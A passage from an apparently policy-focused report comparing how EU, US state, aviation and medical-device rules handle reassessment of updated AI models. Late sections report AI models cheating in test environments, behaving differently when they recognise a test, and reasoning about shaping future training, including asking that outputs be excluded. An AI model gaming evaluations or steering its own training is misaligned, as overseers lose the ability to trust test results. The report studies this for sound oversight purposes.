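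Higher scores count against a new model because the rule treats capability as a source of danger. A flagship model that is better than its predecessor at biology or hacking will therefore usually fail the comparison. The rule is more useful for a smaller, cheaper model released alongside a flagship, or for a new version with about the same abilities.

The benchmark condition works less well for a model's tendencies. On a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a lower score is worse, so the condition's wording makes sense only if the developer reverses the scale. The Code lists tendencies and safeguards among the differences to consider, but the developer has to consider only the differences it knows of. Retraining can weaken safeguards without the developer noticing, and a lightweight benchmark of biological knowledge would not reveal this.

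### What a qualifying model is excused from

For each risk where the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to:

- arrange for independent external evaluators to test the model as part of the full assessment;
- give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

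The developer still has to test the model itself, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and file a Model Report explaining how both models meet their conditions.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". He gives the example of a developer training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. He says that if the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it will have very little work specific to those two models.

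The Code excuses less than this suggests, since it doesn't waive the internal evaluations. But it lets a developer write a single Model Report for several models when the developer can't explain one model's assessment without the others, so the smaller models may need little separate paperwork. The greater loss is outside scrutiny, because the developer chooses the reference model, runs the benchmarks and judges the differences, and if its conclusion is favourable, it no longer has to arrange independent testing. The AI Office does receive the developer's reasoning and can ask for more evidence.

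In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters say that they faced difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints, and that they consider the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. This defends the whole chapter rather than the exemption. A more specific defence is that qualified evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on the most capable model. The Code provides for some shortage by also excusing a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

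### Comparison with substantial equivalence

The EU rule is more like the 510(k) comparison than the aviation rule, because the developer compares two complete models and does not have to show that the differences are local.

| | 510(k) procedure | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligible baseline** | A legally marketed device, including one sold before May 28, 1976 | A fully assessed model, or one marketed before the Code came out |
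| **Another company's product** | Allowed | Allowed only with enough information for a full assessment |
| **Baseline with a known safety problem** | Still eligible after a voluntary recall | Not eligible if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable |
| **Purpose and setting** | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| **Technical differences** | Must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness | No known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially |
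| **Test results** | At least as safe and effective | No higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains |
| **Who decides** | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which explains its decision to the AI Office |
| **Baseline later proves unsafe** | The new device keeps its clearance unless the FDA acts separately | The developer has six months to find another baseline or do the work it skipped |

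The six-month rule addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 510(k) procedure, in which a device can be recalled after others have been cleared on the basis of it. Under the Code, a finding against the reference model means that every model that relied on it must be reconsidered. But the dependent model can normally stay on the market during those six months, which is a long time for a product that millions of people may use. If the developer concludes sooner that the model's own risks are unacceptable, it must act without waiting for the deadline.

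Exempting models from before July 2025 repeats the weakness that the Institute of Medicine found in using pre-1976 devices as predicates. The consequences should be smaller here, because a new model can use an exempt model as its baseline only if it is hardly more capable than what was already available in mid-2025. Frontier models have long since passed that level. The exemption could still matter for a less capable model with unusual tendencies.

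The Code is less clear about chains of comparisons. If a developer fully assesses model A and then treats B as similarly safe to A, can B serve as the reference for C? A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. When B loses its "similarly safe" status, the developer must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that B had not completed all of it. On this reading, B can't be a reference, and the developer has to compare C with A. But a developer could argue that B did complete the assessment as the Code applied to it, exemptions included. Minor gains in capability could then add up from one model to the next, as small losses of safety can in a chain of medical devices. The AI Office could settle this by stating that only a model assessed without exemptions can be a reference.

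### Updating a model that is already on the market

A developer can sometimes reuse evidence without the similarity rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the initial training on a vast amount of data) as the same model, including later versions released to the public. The Commission's reason is that developers combine and compress models in so many ways that it is difficult to distinguish one model from another.

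As Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes, no amount of further training by the original developer makes it a new model. Aviation has no such rule, since a manufacturer that changes an aircraft enough must apply for a new type certificate. The developer of an AI model instead has a continuing duty to assess it. Under the Code, it must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the argument that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include:

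- a material change in capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training;
- access to additional tools, or more computation for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving this model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or other developments that cast doubt on the old tests.

This list covers changes of use as well as changes of design. A developer that gives an unchanged model permission to send email may have to reassess it, as an aircraft manufacturer would when converting a landplane to operate on water. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed version.

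Even then, the developer doesn't need to duplicate parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This again relies on the locality assumption, because the developer must decide which old results the change left intact. The Code gives no procedure for deciding this, and it has nothing like the FAA committee's proposed rule that an area of unknown status counts as affected unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

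A developer may also fail to recognise that a change is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and a developer with that expectation would see no reason for a full reassessment. The Code's main protection against this is a series of lighter tests during the model's life. Signatories choose when to run them, for example based on elapsed time, added training or wider access, and must justify the choice in their published or confidential safety frameworks. These tests help only if they cover the behaviour that changed, and the Code might not have required developers to assess sycophancy.

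### When another company modifies the model

The Commission uses a numerical threshold when a different company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original is an indication of such a change.

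For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

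This threshold is a poor guide to whether old safety results still hold. Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a company that keeps the model the same size needs about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach the threshold. Yet researchers have severely weakened safeguards by training on as few as 100 harmless examples. The modification most likely to invalidate a safety test may therefore use millions of times less computation than the threshold.

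The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect measure of capability and that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It calls the criterion forward-looking and may change it. The *General FAQ* adds that a high threshold spares most companies that build on existing models from excessive regulation. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should carry a provider's legal duties, but it does not settle who retests a model after a small, harmful modification. The Code covers part of this gap by requiring the original developer's safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning, where that is appropriate to how the developer releases the model.

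### California and New York

American state laws focus on disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The developer can include all this in a system card, a document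 about a model's abilities and testing that many developers already publish.

The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides, and must follow that framework. It can change its criterion, but if the change to the framework is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion they use.

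The law also doesn't require a large developer to test a modified version again. The report summarises whatever assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework allows results from an earlier model to be used for a particular risk, the developer can apparently report those results, as long as it doesn't mislead readers about what it tested.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost identical provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the transparency report was added to the original New York law from California's. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer that fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework will then face a penalty of up to $1 million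 for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

If developers write the definition themselves, a company can set its criterion high enough to avoid reporting on most updates. California's legislature wanted to make disclosure more consistent, but letting each developer choose its own criterion may not achieve that. However, a fixed legal definition would have to rely on something measurable, which may track the risk poorly, as the EU's one-third threshold does. A developer's published criterion also gives critics something specific to challenge.

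### Developers' own triggers for reassessment

The leading developers set such criteria for themselves before any law required them to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions of their frameworks in force in late 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to repeat evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's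 Preparedness Framework version 2 set no such numbers. It covered any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards didn't address, including minor updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

OpenAI's wording is closer to what matters, but the company can recognise an unexpected gain only after testing for it. The calendar limits are cruder but harder to evade. Anthropic's rule also compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small updates could not continue indefinitely without a new assessment.

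Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). One argument for the change, set out in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar reason to argue that a change is "not significant".

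The new policy sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once a model reaches certain thresholds, its developer should make a strong case that it doesn't significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe. According to GovAI, Anthropic promises to work towards these standards, but not to meet them alone or in all circumstances. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on Risk Reports, with rules on their timing and on review by outsiders. If an unfavourable assessment has weaker consequences, a company may be more candid about what its models can do, but the assessment also does less to restrain it.

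### Whether small changes add up

The rules differ most in how they treat a long series of updates, each too small to matter by itself.

| Rule | Baseline | Who applies it | Accumulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU similarity rule | A safe reference model | The developer | Limited if every reference needs an unreduced assessment |
| EU report updates | The model covered by the current Model Report | The developer | Counts until the next report |
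| EU one-third threshold | The original model's training computation | The company modifying it | Worded for a single modification |
| California and New York | An existing frontier model | The developer | Depends on the developer's criterion |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | The last comprehensively assessed model | Anthropic | Counted, with a six-month limit |

California and New York add up a model's training computation to decide whether it is large enough for their laws to cover. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train becomes a frontier model if the developer later uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. But once the model is covered, neither law requires the developer to compare the latest version with the last one it assessed.

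The EU's six-monthly reports give the AI Office a chance to notice gradual change in a developer's most capable models. But each new report becomes the baseline for the next, as a new clearance does for a medical device. The developer must include a changelog explaining how and why it updated the report, so the AI Office could trace the changes back to the first assessment. The Code doesn't require the developer to repeat the original comparison.

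## Which certification practices work for model versions

Suppose a developer sells a general assistant that can work on a customer's computer. Among other harms, the developer tests for the assistant deleting files without permission. Version 1 has had a full evaluation, and customers have since used it in 200 million monitored sessions without such a deletion. The developer then trains the model further on examples of long office tasks and wants to release the result as version 1.1. The instructions, tools and filters stay the same.

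### One update under three sets of rules

Under the FAA's procedure, the developer could easily name version 1 as its baseline and list the new training data. Identifying the affected areas would be harder. If a separate program asks the customer to confirm each deletion, its code is unchanged, so earlier tests of that code still count. But nearly every behaviour of the network is undetermined, and under the rulemaking committee's proposed default the developer would have to demonstrate each one again. The 200 million clean sessions would not help much. An engineer can reuse an old load test if it showed that the frame was stronger than required, but a developer has no established way to measure how much further training a safe behaviour can withstand.

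A 510(k) reviewer would probably let the comparison go ahead, because both versions have the same intended use and the question of whether the assistant deletes files applied to version 1 too. The decision would then depend on test data, and the versions would look equivalent if each completed 10,000 sessions without a deletion. But that result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That bound is 20,000 times the limit that version 1's operating record supports, so version 1.1 could be thousands of times worse than version 1 and still have a good chance of passing.

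An assessor applying the proven-in-use argument would accept the whole record as evidence for version 1 only. The developer would need another 200 million clean sessions to make the same claim for version 1.1.

### What the old record is worth

The zero-failure rule gives version 1 a limit of 3 divided by 200 million, or 1.5 deletions per 100 million sessions, with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that sessions are independent, that customers keep using the assistant as before and that the monitor catches every failure. If the monitor catches only one failure in ten, the limit is ten times as high. The limit also changes if it is counted per opportunity to fail instead of per session. If the assistant could reach a customer's files in only one session in 1,000, the record contains 200,000 opportunities, and the limit is 1,500 deletions per 100 million opportunities.

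The replacement model of Littlewood and colleagues gives version 1.1 some credit for this record. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that version 1 meets its limit and 90 percent sure that version 1.1 is no worse (αA = 0.05 and c = 0.9). The second figure is invented. Before any tests of version 1.1, the worst-case expected rate is 15 percent. Clean tests bring it down quickly:

| Clean test sessions of version 1.1 | Worst-case expected deletions per 100 million sessions |
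|---|---|
| 10,000 | 610 |
| 100,000 | 63 |
| 1 million | 7.6 |
| 4 million | 3.0 |

After 10,000 tests, the expected failure rate is about 600 per 100 million, some 400 times version 1's limit. The ratio is rough because it compares an expected rate with a confidence limit. The old record still lowers the estimate. An observer who ignored it and considered every failure rate equally likely before testing would estimate 10,000 per 100 million after the same tests.

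As with the nuclear protection system, the value of c matters less than the number of tests. After 10,000 tests, the figure is about 3,200 with c at 0.5 and about 230 with c at 0.99. A developer that can simulate a million realistic sessions should therefore do so rather than argue about c. Making the sessions realistic is the hard part, because the calculation assumes that they have the same mix of tasks as real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

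### Practices that transfer, and at what cost

AI developers can keep a fixed reference version more easily than makers of aircraft or implants can. Nobody can put a hip implant from the 1960s through a new trial, but a company that stores version 1's weights, instructions and tools can run a newly invented test on versions 1 and 1.9 on the same day.

Comparing new versions with the reference also reveals slow decline. Suppose a model complies with 1.0 percent of harmful requests, each of four updates adds 0.3 percentage points, and the developer tests every version on 3,000 fresh requests. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, there is a roughly even chance that no comparison will show a statistically significant change. If the developer compares the fourth update with version 1, the test will detect the rise to 2.2 percent about 96 percent of the time.

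Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company building its product on somebody else's model cannot assume that the configuration it assessed will stay frozen, because the supplier can change the model without notice. To have a baseline, such a company needs a contract that guarantees access to a named version.

Accumulated change is harder to track for a model, which has no quantity like thrust or weight whose changes can be added up. Training computation is easy to count but is a poor measure of change, as the EU's one-third threshold shows. Measuring how each new version differs from the reference version works better.

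The same problem affects a proposal in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which deals with companies that modify other companies' models. It borrows aviation's tiers, so minor updates might go ahead with little or no oversight, while major ones would trigger a full re-evaluation. But an update's size doesn't show which tier it belongs in, and the paper notes that a threshold based on cost would miss cheap modifications that remove safeguards. The tier would have to depend on test results, so even a "minor" update needs substantial testing first.

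A more promising idea in the paper is "buffers", extra safety margins that the original developer leaves for likely modifications. They are the closest equivalent to spare strength in a fuselage frame. To set the margin, the developer would have to retrain copies of the model in many ways and measure how much the tested behaviours change. The margin would cover only the kinds of retraining the developer had tried.

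When a developer can't determine whether a change affected a behaviour, it should treat the behaviour as affected by default. Developers have the resources to rerun every automated test. For tests that need scarce experts, a developer could repeat those for the most serious harms after every retraining and the rest on a schedule. It should then record that it skipped some tests because experts were scarce, instead of calling the behaviours they cover unaffected.

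Change plans agreed in advance suit model updates best, because they rely on retesting the finished product rather than on a claim that the change is local. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats them as the key regulatory mechanism for medical agents that keep changing after approval. For the office assistant, the developer and an outside evaluator could agree before training starts on the test sessions, the pass mark, and what happens if the model fails or if expert testers find that it feels slightly off. OpenAI had to decide that last question on the spot in April 2025.

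However, a plan for a general assistant can't list every use. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly objects that the FDA's existing plans do not fully account for models that people can tune or prompt for many different tasks. A workable plan would therefore cover named harms and uses, and leave the rest to other safeguards.

The plan also has to specify who grades the tests. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge helped to select. This precaution makes sense outside medicine too. If the same judge chooses the training examples and grades the release test, version 1.1 may pass because training has fitted it to the judge's errors. Using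 a judge from another model family is only a partial remedy. The paper cites evidence, much of it from preprints, that judges from different families share errors.

Restarting the operating record need not be ruinous for the developer of a popular assistant, as it was for the maker of temperature sensors. At 10 million sessions a day, version 1.1 would match version 1's record in 20 days. Customers bear the risk while the record accumulates, but a staged release reduces it. If the developer gives version 1.1 to 1 percent of its customers for three days, it collects 300,000 sessions. If all are clean, the worst-case expected rate under the replacement model is about 22 per 100 million. Those customers have to be typical, so volunteers who enjoy trying new software would be a poor choice.

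### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA can ask whether two devices have the same intended use because each has a fairly definite one. If a developer defines an AI model's intended use as "helping with whatever the customer asks", any two assistants would pass this comparison.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI* that regulators of medical products mostly know where to look for harm, such as damage to the liver, and can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them received the same molecule or implant. With AI, companies further along the supply chain retrain models and build them into other software, so it is unclear which incidents to group together or what counts as a new product. Testers also tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008,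 which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Attackers widen the difference. Some users search for ways past a model's safeguards and share what they find, and a wing's exposure to weather involves no such search. Statistics from past sessions are easier to apply to accidental file deletion than to help with a cyberattack. For cyberattacks, 200 million clean sessions might all predate the publication of a method that works, and the failures would then arrive together, as they do in a program that mishandles February 29. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) concludes that developers have to keep revising a model's safety case as people discover new methods. Aviation offers only limited help because its cybersecurity assessments follow the routes an attacker could take through known connections, while any sentence can be a route into a language model.

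Unlike a fuselage, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two successive versions of an Anthropic model in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. In half the comparison, the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
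|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who used only the labelled environment would conclude that the new version cheats about an eighth as often as the old one. Without the label, it cheats about 60 percent as often. The new version cheats less either way, but the size of the improvement depends mostly on how recognisable the test is. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the versions in this one environment, and the write-up describes the results as very tentative. Still, they undermine the assumption behind every comparison of versions that the same test measures the same thing in both.

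*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct the safety results for it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing within a few months.

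OpenAI has reported that an internal model's reasoning during training sometimes addressed how its actions might shape future models. In some cases the model generated requests for the company to exclude its outputs from training. If such reasoning affects a model's behavior, the developer is no longer the only source of differences between successive versions.

Greater capability can make an unchanged tendency more dangerous. Suppose both versions of the office assistant have the same tiny chance of a wrongful deletion at each step, but version 1 took 20 steps in a typical session and version 1.1 takes 1,000. The rate of wrongful deletions per session rises fiftyfold. Something similar happened in aviation when Boeing extended MCAS without revising its safety assessment. Developers should reassess old weaknesses whenever a model gains abilities, tools or time to work.

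Fast releases cause a different problem. If the developer replaces the office assistant every four weeks, a new version needs 20 of its 28 days to match its predecessor's record, which leaves about a week before the next release. Automated testing can keep up with that pace, but trials with human experts may not.

### The dispute over an FDA or an FAA for AI

Several prominent people want powerful models to need government approval before release. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called for an approval system like the FDA's. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the government's AI testing centre, with a budget of $15 million, is too small to assess models systematically.

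Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the example of aviation. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test models above a computing threshold for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. The essay also calls for faster FDA drug approval, because he expects AI to make drugs safer and more predictable, while AI itself brings new and fast-moving dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's competing proposal gives its evaluator no power to block a release, and that most of what the proposal needs does not exist yet.

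The main objection to requiring approval before release is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a White House adviser's suggestion that models be "proven safe" as drugs are. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after Europe and did not clear for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm, because the model might be useful across the whole economy. It also argues that large companies can survive an approval process better than small ones.

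According to the essay, models also often last only 10 to 15 months. A review as long as the 151-day median for machine-learning devices in 2024 would take a third to a half of that time. This is a serious objection to fully reviewing every version, but a weaker one to fully reviewing an occasional reference version and using agreed tests for the updates in between, which is how aircraft and device regulators avoid the same problem. The essay and Amodei's outline both focus on whether a model should need approval at all. But for a company that releases updates every few weeks, the rule for changed versions would determine most of the cost and much of the protection.

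The Cato Institute (2026) objects that an AI regulator modelled on the FDA would probably punish companies the government dislikes. Amodei's proposal calls for safeguards against favouritism and limits the blocking power to the four risks. Requiring approval for every update would still create more opportunities for political pressure, which is another reason to settle tests and pass marks beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses an alternative modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. A supervisor of that kind would still have to decide what evidence an update needs.

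Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, but they expect better testing methods and experience with other rules to help. In their account, approval works because mandatory testing and the power to refuse reinforce each other. Companies, they say, test more, and more carefully, when a regulator can turn a product down. They also give a reason to distrust any scheme that releases a product first and collects the evidence later. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

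### Safety cases that borrow from engineering

AI developers and researchers have also adopted the safety case from engineering. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), every safety case includes a stated scope within which its argument holds. A strict scope would name one model version and one setting, so the argument would not cover an updated model until someone had reviewed it.

Lee and colleagues think the traditional form needs more adaptation than that. They contrast aircraft software, which is "frozen after certification", with AI systems that change through retraining, new data and new tools, and conclude that developers must regenerate claims and evidence as a system evolves. This contrast is a little overstated, since manufacturers do change certified aircraft software and the FAA has long had rules for deciding which tests to repeat. The real difference is that developers cannot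 trace a change through a neural network the way aircraft engineers can trace an edit through documented interfaces.

Aviation sets numerical limits for whole systems. For airborne software, the DO-178 standard relies on requirements, reviews and tests that engineers can trace to one another, and it doesn't include reliability estimates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates the precedent when it presents DO-178 as proof that measurable safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems. A regulator who wants a measured failure rate for a model will find more help in the statistics used for nuclear protection systems.

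*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by safety engineers, objects that most AI safety cases are made only at the point of release and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. The paper argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". It calls for a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

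The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt complains instead that safety cases make people reason worse, and says developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism applies to "paper safety", engineers' term for a document written to confirm a decision already made, and that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They describe good practice, but assessing hazards during development does not guarantee it, as the 737 MAX showed.

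Their emphasis on development suggests that a company might carry over evidence about its methods, such as how it screens training data, from one model version to the next, even when it has to discard old test results. This evidence deserves some weight, but not much by itself. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, even ten good releases from the same process would leave substantial doubt about the next.
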